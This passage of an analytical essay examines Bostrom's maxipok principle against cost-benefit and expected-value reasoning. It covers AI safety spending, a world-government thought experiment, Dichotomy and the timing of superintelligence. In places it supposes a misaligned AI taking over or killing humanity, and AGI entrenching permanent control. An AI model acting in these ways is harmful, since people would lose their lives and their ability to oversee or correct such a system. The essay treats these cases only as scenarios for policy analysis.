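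Refuges are an exception. A bunker would save very few of the people alive today, so it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit test, but its occupants might rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley would justify funding refuges by counting people's altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. This has some precedent, since the US Department of Justice has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it.

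Longtermists may try to raise that $5 by persuading people. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure was 50% among those the researchers prompted to think about long-term consequences, though agreeing with a survey statement is much easier than paying a tax. But Shulman and Thornley don't want longtermists to press governments for more than citizens are willing to pay, even in private, and even after every project that passes the test is funded.

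### Principle or political legitimacy

This proposal limits maxipok without disputing the value of the future. Someone who follows maxipok can accept the practical part of the argument. If voters would soon reverse a strong longtermist policy, or would stop trusting longtermists because of it, demanding one does little for safety, and asking for less is a better way to follow maxipok.

However, if an official could move $100 billion from pensions to AI safety with no chance of discovery, the practical argument would no longer apply. Maxipok taken literally would require the transfer, even for a tiny reduction in existential risk. Shulman and Thornley could still object, because they think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. This limit of political legitimacy, like a side constraint, restricts how people may pursue existential safety without changing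 how much safety is worth. It leaves private donors free to follow maxipok with their own money, and it becomes less strict if voters come to care more about the future.

A defender of maxipok might say that the rule never applied to governments, since Bostrom restricted it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and a government acts for its citizens. This avoids the conflict, but it means that maxipok provides little guidance on taxes or AI regulation, which may matter more than anything donors do.

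One objection to the appeal to legitimacy is that future people can't vote, and we don't usually think a majority may impose any risk it likes on people who have no say. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether people who might never exist have a claim on us, which is the old dispute between impersonal and person-affecting views. Bostrom thought it plausible that most people alive today would favour reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation, even with no one speaking for future generations. They might well support the $400 billion package, but it is much harder to believe that they would give up their pensions to reduce the risk by 10⁻⁸.

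### Jones's model of AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by limiting economic activity, giving up nearly 4% of a year's national income. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's US national income per person.

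In his model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the period, V is the value of the person's remaining life, and β discounts V because it comes later. More spending on safety lowers δ but leaves less to consume. Spending is optimal when another dollar for safety would add as much benefit as consuming that dollar.

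In the main version of Jones's model, the period lasts ten years and the risk without any spending is 1%. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The person is entirely selfish, giving no weight to future generations. Jones assumes that AI will be developed. (An earlier model of his, about how much risk to accept for faster growth, is relevant to when to launch superintelligence.) The table shows the share of national income he recommends spending each year when one assumption is changed at a time.

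| Assumption | Recommended share of national income |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The selfish person spent 8.1% on average and at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third, where the risk was low or hard to reduce, the best choice was to spend nothing.

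These shares look too high by Jones's own figures. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk in the main version is worth about 60% of one year's income. Spending 15.8% for ten years costs 158% of a year's income and removes only two thirds of that risk. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but to count ten years of spending as one. Counting all ten years makes 15.8% the right share for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% the right share for a risk of 5%. At a risk of 1%, the selfish person should spend nothing.

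That correction weakens Jones's headline result but doesn't make AI safety a bad investment. He cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median estimates of the risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He is also pessimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. In his main version, the first $1 billion lowers it by about one in eight million, while Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies a reduction 80 times as large. If they are closer to the truth, early spending is easily worthwhile even at a risk of 1%, although the best projects would presumably run out long before spending reached several per cent of national income.

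In Jones's model, the recommended spending on safety depends heavily on how many future people are counted. His last row adds a single generation the size of the present population. With 10¹⁶ future lives instead, the recommended spending is more than 95% of income, with or without the correction. It is below 100% only because people have to consume something.

This casts some doubt on the claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy. With the correction and a 10% risk, selfish spending removes about 3.3 of the 5 removable percentage points. A follower of maxipok would still want to remove the other 1.7. The claim is more plausible if a few cheap projects can remove most of the risk, as Shulman and Thornley expect.

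### Actual spending in 2025 and 2026

One per cent of US national income is about $280 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on AI risk is out of date. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders, lists AI safety grants totalling roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Donors alone may now be spending more each year than the $1 billion or so that Shulman and Thornley's package would provide for AI.

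Governments spend much less. The US government's main centre for testing advanced AI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. A bill in Congress would double that, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. The think tank IFP puts the minimum useful budget at $26 million. Britain's science and technology ministry has budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that.

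These figures exclude AI companies' own spending on safety. Even if that were ten times the philanthropic total, all the spending together would be less than 0.1% of US national income.

A bigger budget reduces risk only if the institution spending it works well. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) described the American centre as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its staff had also been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

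### Who gains from existential safety

Bostrom explains the low spending by noting that existential safety is a global public good. Nobody can be excluded from it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. Markets tend to undersupply such goods because whoever pays for them receives only a small part of the benefit.

At $10 million a life, a $1 billion programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 is worth $100 to each American, so no individual would buy it alone. It is worth $33 billion to the United States as a whole, which is 4% of its value to everyone alive if all countries use the American price, though poorer countries use lower figures. A government that considers only its own citizens will therefore reject many projects that would be good for the world. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage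 points, which on their conservative figures is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could sensibly share the cost.

AI companies have another reason to spend too little on safety, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Jones suggests that governments might tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

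International cooperation would solve only part of the problem. Bostrom points out that even a world state would gain only the benefits to people already alive. Future people would pay enormous sums for a little more safety now, but they have no way to pay the people who could provide it. He also notes that some dangers need every country's cooperation. A single country could build a defence against asteroids, but if one country refuses to stop developing a dangerous technology, the restraint of all the others could be useless.

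### Where maxipok and cost-benefit analysis part

The table shows the smallest reduction in risk that would make a programme of a given cost worthwhile, valuing each life at $10 million. It first counts only living Americans, then counts 10¹⁶ future lives at the same value, despite the problems with doing so.

| Cost of the programme | Smallest worthwhile reduction, Americans only | Smallest worthwhile reduction, 10¹⁶ future lives |
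|---|---|---|
| $33 million | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| $1 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| $100 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹² |
| $1 trillion | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Both Maxipok and ordinary cost-benefit analysis support a programme that achieves at least the risk reduction in the middle column, provided no other use of the money would improve safety more. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 10⁻⁵, which is about 30 times what cost-benefit analysis requires. If AI safety work is a thousand times less effective than they guessed, the reduction is 10⁻⁸ and the programme fails the cost-benefit test. It still passes an expected-value test with 10¹⁶ lives, and would do so even if it were a million times less effective again, while Maxipok taken literally sets no minimum reduction.

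The two approaches can also lead to different priorities among worthwhile programmes. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from it at 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore an excellent way to save living people but, unless war makes other existential risks much worse, a less effective way to secure an OK outcome. With a fixed budget, a government following maxipok would probably move money from nuclear arms control to AI safety, even if more of its own citizens died as a result.

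## A world government that ends extinction risk but makes the future worse

Reducing existential risk usually requires money or time. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a case in which it requires giving up part of the future's value instead. Small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to zero. But the world government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and locks in more authoritarian control, which makes civilization 5% less valuable at every future time.

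Maxipok favours the world government, because a civilization that keeps 95% of its value has avoided existential catastrophe. Let V be the value of the future if humanity survives without the world government, and leave other dangers aside. The status quo then has an expected value of 0.99V, and the world government has 0.95V.

Raising the estimate of V does not strengthen the case for maxipok here, because the gain from removing the risk and the loss from a worse future are both proportional to V. A government that completely removes an extinction risk is worth having only if the share of the future's value lost under it is smaller than the risk. Removing a 1% risk therefore justifies losing up to 1% of the future's value.

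### What the example takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the danger ends with this century. If terrorists posed a 1% risk every century and only a world government could stop them, humanity without one would have a 95.1% chance of surviving five centuries and a 94.1% chance of surviving six. So a permanent world government would be the better choice if the danger lasted six centuries or more.

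The example also depends on the loss being certain and modest, because maxipok goes wrong only when the harm falls short of an existential catastrophe. Suppose instead that the world government has a 95% chance of doing no harm and a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroys nearly all the future's value. Its expected value is still 0.95V. But such a tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so the probability of an OK outcome falls from 99% to 95%, and under maxipok we should reject the government. Many real objections to a world government are of this kind, as Bostrom's warnings about permanent repression suggest.

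### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action x with a baseline b, in which people waste the time or money they control. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they take it and avoid catastrophe. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

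(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, the good it does by changing the probability of catastrophe. The term after it is the trajectory impact, the good the action does by changing how valuable the future is without a catastrophe. For the world government, Px is 1, Pb is 0.99, Kx is 0.95V and Kb is V. The table compares the world government with two invented alternatives: a treaty that halves the risk but makes the future 0.2% less valuable, and a reform that makes the future 1% better without affecting the risk.

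| Option | Chance of an OK outcome | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World government | 100% | +0.01V | −0.05V | −0.04V |
| Treaty | 99.5% | +0.005V | −0.002V | +0.003V |
| Reform | 99% | 0 | +0.0099V | +0.0099V |

Maxipok ranks the world government first and the reform equal to doing nothing, whereas ranking by expected value puts the reform first and the world government last.

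In MacAskill and Assadi's precise version, maxipok is the claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best in overall impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. The reform has the largest overall impact in the table but no existential impact, so the claim is false if important real choices resemble this one.

### Dichotomy

The main defence of maxipok against this case is that real choices do not resemble it. The defence relies on Dichotomy, the claim that the difference humanity and its successors make to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high value, whatever people do now. If Dichotomy is true, a government would almost certainly not leave the future 5% worse, because the value of such a future would lie between those two extremes.

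The argument from Dichotomy to maxipok needs two further assumptions. People must be able to meaningfully change the probability of a near-worthless future, and differences in value within each group must be very small compared with the gap between the groups. How small depends on how much people can reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower existential risk by one in 100,000. A project that made every good future better by one part in 100,000 would do about as much good, so the good futures would have to be almost identical in value for maxipok to hold at that scale.

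Dichotomy looks doubtful at first sight because a dictator with permanent control of the world could try to make the future as good as possible, as bad as possible, or anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi consider three ways to defend Dichotomy.

### Whether good societies become near-best ones

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. If so, a world government's early faults might disappear.

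Growing wealth gives some reason to expect this. People's selfish wants become less pressing as they get richer, while a wish to do good may not. Suppose that someone who spends x on themselves and y on moral goods has a utility of

ln(x) + 0.001y,

so that they care about morality only slightly. They spend their first 1,000 units on themselves and everything after that on moral goods. With 1,000 units they give nothing, but with a billion they give 99.9999%. If settling space makes people that rich, even faint moral concern could direct most of the resources in the cosmos.

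But other wants may never be satisfied either. Some people might want to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive is satisfied once they are, but a society full of such people could compete forever. People with strong moral motives could also be mistaken about morality and fill the universe with temples to their god.

A defender could reply that people who want to do whatever is right will tend to agree as they share evidence and arguments. But a dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The world government in the example would also make convergence on what is right less likely, because it reduces the moral diversity from which better ideas might come.

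### Whether value has a low ceiling

If the value of the future has an upper limit, many futures could come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people. Their common-sense intuitions are that no future is good enough to justify trading this one for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. MacAskill gave a less extreme example in a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025). He found it problematic to trade such a utopia for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, even though the gamble has twice the expected value if value grows in proportion to size.

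Whether a ceiling on value saves maxipok depends on how high the ceiling is. We can illustrate this with the formula used earlier to cap value in response to fanaticism, 1 − exp(−N/c). We assume that the future holds 10¹⁶ lives and that the world government does harm equivalent to losing 5% of them.

| Where value levels off (c) | Share of the future's value lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² lives | Almost none | World government |
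| 10¹⁵ lives | 0.003% | World government |
| 10¹⁶ lives | 3% | Status quo |
| 10¹⁷ lives | 4.8% | Status quo |

A low ceiling therefore supports maxipok's conclusion. But if the ceiling is so low that the world is already close to it, survival adds little value, and there is no longer a case for prioritising the long-term future.

MacAskill and Assadi add that even a low ceiling may make no practical difference if the universe already contains vast numbers of other beings. Humanity's future would then be a small addition to the total, and for small additions a capped scale behaves much like an uncapped one. This is true of some curves, such as N/(N + c), but not of the exponential curve used here, because the other beings reduce the value of humanity's whole future and the value of the lost 5% by the same factor, leaving the comparison unchanged.

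Their objection about very bad futures is stronger, because it is hard to believe that suffering has a similar limit. They imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. A new technology has a probability p of painlessly ending civilization before this begins, but otherwise makes the hell ten times as large. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, people should use the technology when p is above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as p below 0.1, which swaps the two outcomes.)

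If value has a low upper bound but no lower bound, bad futures can differ enormously in how bad they are, so Dichotomy fails. Survival may even be bad in expectation. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems, and if a utopia in one solar system is already near the upper bound, a universe optimized for suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as that utopia is good. A chance of about one in 10²² of such a universe would be enough to outweigh the utopia. Promoting extinction might then be one of the best things to do, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

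### Whether the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest

Futures could also split into two groups if one use of resources were far better than nearly all the others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates it most efficiently. A civilization that didn't make valorium would achieve almost nothing compared with the enormous value achieved by one that did.

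To make this testable, they consider how people are likely to use resources if humanity survives. Some uses will be close to the best, and others will do some good but fall well short. The hypothesis is true if the lesser uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the near-best ones.

How far the best future is ahead of the likely ones depends on how people are likely to use resources. Nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but this doesn't show that the gap is large, since nearly every possible arrangement also fails to be a working car and General Motors still makes cars.

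The evidence from human experience is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. These findings could be consistent if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but some kinds are far more intense than others.

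MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of that time. Preferring the ten good years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have known. Yet people may be unable to imagine such an experience. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in minutes but cannot gain nearly as much so quickly, so evolution may have made pain more intense than joy. Other minds might not have that imbalance. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the hypothesis, and think it would not establish Dichotomy anyway.

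### Divided resources and uncertain values

Even if valorium is vastly better than anything else, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might produce it. If the groups that did held 30% of the resources, the future would achieve about 30% of its potential value, which is neither near zero nor near the maximum.

Influencing the share of resources that goes to the best use could matter more than reducing existential risk. Let P be the probability of an OK outcome, s that share, and M the value of a future in which all resources go to the best use. If the other uses are worth almost nothing, the expected value of the future is P × s × M. Raising the share by one percentage point adds 0.01 × P × M, while raising the probability by one percentage point adds 0.01 × s × M. If P is 90% and s is 30%, raising the share by a point adds three times as much value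 as reducing existential risk by a point.

One reader objected that dividing space among very many groups could support maxipok. The groups' differences would average out, leaving a total that is hard to influence, so surviving until the division would matter most. This is a reasonable point about efforts to improve a single group. It has less force against changes that affect all of them, such as changes to the rules for dividing space or to the values of the civilization the settlers come from.

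MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody should be confident in Dichotomy. Someone who is unsure whether the distribution of possible futures has two peaks should average it with a smoother one, which gives some probability to futures of intermediate value.

Uncertainty could still favour Dichotomy if much more is at stake when it is true. The valorium hypothesis might have this effect, since on some ways of comparing moral theories it makes the best futures far better. But the same reasoning favours even more extreme hypotheses. Suppose one theory makes the best use of resources 1,000 times as good as typical uses, and another makes it 100,000 times as good. The second matters more in expectation unless it is at least 100 times less likely. A theory with a ratio of ten billion may matter more still, and there is no obvious place to stop. MacAskill and Assadi reject this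 argument because it gives too much weight to theories with extreme stakes.

### How long the world government would have to last

Someone who rejects Dichotomy might still defend maxipok by arguing that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. Wars, dictatorships and changes in values may seem decisive at the time, but their effects may fade over millions of years.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would justify a different rule, which is to maximize the probability that civilization survives in some form. If the effects of everything except extinction fade, then so would those of a tyranny that seemed permanent. By their definition, a civilization of AI systems that had replaced humans would count as survival, so the new rule would not recommend work on AI alignment. Maxipok does recommend it, because an AI takeover could destroy most of the future's value.

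They also doubt that other effects fade. Lock-in occurs when civilization enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they consider this at least as likely this century as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, it could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with earlier versions to check that its goals had not changed. Settling space could also make early arrangements permanent. Protective dust clouds, the distances between stars and threats to destroy the contested resources might let a group hold its territory against a much stronger attacker.

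A government need not start with these powers. A dictator who is secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and develop AGI during those twenty years.

How much harm a bad world government does depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the future's value is spread evenly over a billion years, a government that makes life 5% worse for a century reduces that value by five billionths, which is trivial compared with a 1% risk of extinction. The government would have to last 200 million years to reduce the future's value by 1%. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each century would last about 10,000 years on average. For the average to reach 200 million years, that chance would have to be about one in two million per century.

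That is an extraordinary degree of stability, but defenders of maxipok often need to assume something similar. Thorstad objected that Bostrom's estimates of a vast future require existential risk to fall almost to zero and stay there. Those who reply that aligned AI could keep humanity safe for millions of years can hardly dismiss the idea that AI could keep a government in power for as long.

In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of improving values and institutions may fade unless a lock-in occurs soon. His instinct was that extinction is at least as likely this century as lock-in, though he had not thought about it much. MacAskill thought lock-in was quite a bit more likely. AI also may not preserve a system perfectly, since new evidence might change how it interprets its instructions.

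Rejecting the government can be right even if its harm might not last. If the harm either becomes permanent or fades quickly, rejection is right when the chance of permanence is above 20%, because a 20% chance of a 5% loss is an expected loss of 1%, which equals the gain from ending extinction risk. Uncertainty about Dichotomy lowers the expected loss further. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that intermediate futures are possible, and a 30% chance that the government would then be permanent, should accept it, because the chance of a lasting loss is only 15%. If the 30% rises to 50%, the chance of a lasting loss is 25%, and they should reject it.

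### Defending maxipok as a heuristic

MacAskill and Assadi's conclusion resembles Beckstead's from 2013. Beckstead proposed replacing the aim of reducing existential risk with the broader aim of creating good trajectory changes, which he thought favoured broad work such as improving education, science and politics.

In his e-mail to Beckstead, Bostrom warned that a philosopher can keep weakening a principle to make it safer until it becomes "do what is best" and achieves "perfect sterility". A useful principle has to identify something in the world for people to work on.

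A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's work replied in 2026 that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it cannot be false. The reader added that one example of it failing does not show that people should abandon it, and that MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that their own suggestions would work better in practice.

The reader also offered a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value the future would otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. This version seems more plausible than the strict one and would make maxipok a good guide to most decisions about lock-in. But it still doesn't help with a world government that lowers the future's value by 5% or, as the reader acknowledged, with a division of space between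 good and bad civilizations.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the longer paper, proposes replacing Maxipok with work on "grand challenges". These are events whose surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They include deciding the legal rights of digital minds, allocating resources in space and designing the first global institutions. Some of the proposed measures would delay lock-in, such as requiring governments to reauthorize major treaties. A world government with a charter that expired after 50 years might provide most of the protection against bioterrorism with much less risk of permanent harm, provided it actually gave up power.

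Maxipok has a political advantage. Another reader observed that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. However, people who agree on the goal may still disagree on how to reach it. A commenter on Forethought's summary pointed out that people who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree over whether to slow its development or press on and try to solve alignment first.

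### The Existential Choices debate

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, had already held a public debate on these priorities, called *existential choices debate week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025. Readers debated whether the next person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive. According to *Announcing*, they could place their picture on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and add their reasons.

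The word "we" caused confusion because it covered all intelligent life originating on Earth, so MacAskill distinguished human extinction from total extinction. The first could happen without the second if AI systems killed every human and built a civilization of their own, or if another species evolved high intelligence. Under the debate's definition, most AI safety work would count as improving futures in which "we" survive, although maxipok treats much of it as reducing existential risk.

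Estimates of total extinction varied widely. In the symposium, MacAskill put the chance of passing the point of no return this century at roughly 1% to 5%, while the commenter finm thought literal extinction was much less than 1% likely. Greg Colbourn, an advocate of pausing AI development, put the chance of extinction at about 90% without a global moratorium, because he expected a misaligned superintelligence to destroy the biosphere and did not think the AI would count as life that matters morally.

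Many voters who favoured preventing extinction doubted that anyone could reliably improve the distant future. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* added that visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, whereas survival is good on most moral outlooks. Voters on the other side argued that a future full of suffering might not be worth securing, or that plenty of people already have selfish reasons to prevent extinction.

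MacAskill relied on a version of that last argument. Ordinary people will pay a great deal to avoid dying, but hardly anyone is working to ensure that distant resources go to their best use. He acknowledged that progress might be difficult, and compared the field with work on AI takeover, which he had once thought unpromising too. Tyler John, a grantmaker and AI researcher, offered what he called a cynical and oversimplified view that trajectory changes are long-term power grabs by people with particular values. In the world government example, someone has to decide that one form of society is 5% worse than another, and people who value order more than diversity might think it better.

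The independent researcher Michael St Jules argued from a person-affecting view, on which extinction harms the billions of people alive when it happens, while a bad future could harm far more. MacAskill objected that almost anything people do now changes who will exist later, so they cannot benefit particular future individuals. St Jules answered that one can still care how well future people's lives go, whoever those people turn out to be.

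A critic on the EA Forum thought the exercise had little practical use because few projects affect only the risk of extinction or only the quality of the future if humanity survives. Slowing AI or developing it more carefully could improve both. The distinction matters more for narrower projects. Work on the rights of digital minds mainly improves futures in which humanity survives, while preventing asteroid impacts mainly helps humanity survive.

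### How much loss counts as drastic

Maxipok might avoid the problem if the world government itself counted as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition requires a "drastic" loss of potential, which leaves room to argue about how much must be lost. The definition Greaves (2023) came closest to endorsing in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* counts an event as an existential catastrophe if the loss in the expected value of humanity's future is a large fraction of the loss from immediate, painless extinction. She suggested 90% as the fraction but thought 50% would also be reasonable, and she considered a vague definition appropriate for a vague concept.

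Forming the world government lowers expected value from 0.99V to 0.95V, a loss of about 4%. This is not a catastrophe if the threshold is 90% or 50%, but it is if the threshold is 3%, in which case a follower of maxipok would reject the government. If the threshold is almost zero, any choice that lowers expected value is a catastrophe. Avoiding catastrophe then means choosing whatever has the highest expected value, which is the principle maxipok was supposed to simplify.

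Applying a low threshold to the resulting future, instead of to the choice, leads to a different mistake. A future 5% below its potential would then count as an existential catastrophe, as extinction does. Suppose the risk of extinction without the world government were 50%. Accepting the government would be worth 0.95V and refusing it only 0.5V, but maxipok would recommend refusing, because the government would make a "catastrophe" certain.

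Greaves also considered defining potential as the value of the best future that remains possible. She rejected this because of cases such as a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so by this definition no potential has been lost, even though the dictatorship has made that future very unlikely. She concluded that a good definition of lost potential amounts to one based on expected value.

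Because maxipok focuses on avoiding catastrophe, it also leaves out large improvements. Greaves discusses the "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term for an event that raises the expected value of the future by about as much as an existential catastrophe would lower it. Successfully settling space might be one. If humanity were already certain of an OK outcome, maxipok would give no reason to double the value of the future.

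### Futures worse than extinction

Maxipok ranks all catastrophes equally, including extinction and a future full of suffering, although most people would think extinction far better than endless torture. In a footnote to his 2013 paper, Bostrom noted that some theories of value allow for states much worse than death. He called this "hellish severity" but did not explore it.

Suppose that the world government no longer makes ordinary life any worse, but has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a permanent regime of torture. It still removes the 1% risk of extinction, so the probability of an OK outcome rises from 99% to 99.9%, and maxipok supports it. If the torture is 50 times as bad as a good future is good, the expected value is

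0.999V − 0.001 × 50V = 0.949V,

which is again well below 0.99V. MacAskill and Assadi's formula would miss the difference too, because it assigns every catastrophe a value of zero. It needs another term for how an action changes the value of the future if a catastrophe happens.

That term matters for AI. One of the priorities MacAskill listed in the symposium was improving futures that AI systems control, so that even a misaligned AI that killed everyone might create something of value or avoid creating suffering. Under maxipok, this effort would be worthless if the result still fell short of an OK outcome.

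People disagree about how much weight to give these futures. Tyler John expected suffering to be a very small part of what humanity's descendants choose to create, but worried that the worst outcomes could be extremely bad. Greaves describes a sadist who, in this century, creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could equal that of extinction, but she suggests that a definition of existential catastrophe might exclude the case because it is unrealistic and the damage does not last. Bostrom's definition does exclude the case, because it requires a permanent loss. If humanity recovered and flourished, the outcome would be OK, and maxipok would give no reason to prevent the torture.

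## When to launch superintelligence

Superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking, could kill everyone, but it could also cure the diseases and stop the ageing that will otherwise kill everyone alive today. Maxipok gives these benefits almost no weight, because an OK outcome counts the same if it comes a century later. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway, a century's delay matters a great deal, because nearly everyone alive now would die in that time.

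### What delay costs the living

In the 2003 paper where he judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of 10 million years, Bostrom also considered what someone with a person-affecting view should do. He considered two possibilities. In the first, nobody then alive would live to benefit from the settlement of space, so sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people, or 240 billion years in total. Bostrom thought this terrible loss was comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one important cause among several.

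The other possibility is that new technology stops ageing within the lifetimes of people now living, who might then live for an extremely long time. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. A person could then lose an enormous future by dying either in a global catastrophe or of old age before the breakthrough. He concluded that someone with a person-affecting view has to balance safety against speed, though he did not say where the balance lies. He thought a utilitarian who also counts future lives should always choose safety.

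In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to work out when to launch superintelligence. The paper shocked Häggström, who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, but it develops an argument Bostrom sketched 23 years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answered that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

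### Why the limit can be as high as 97%

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumed, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

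(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the 1,400 becomes 60 and the limit falls to 33%.

The general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching when

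x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises from 33% to 67% in the 20-year case, but only from 97% to just under 99% in the 1,400-year case.

These limits are less dramatic than they look, because they show only when a gamble raises average life expectancy. A sensible person might still refuse to trade a fairly secure 40 years for a 3% chance of 1,400. The comparison also leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to launch later, when the risk is lower.

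### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. Let r now stand for that rate of decline, and t for the number of years before launch. A person's expected remaining years are

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The part before the plus sign is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The part after it is their chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

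(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below that level, launching at once is best. The table shows this formula's results for several starting risks and rates of progress.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
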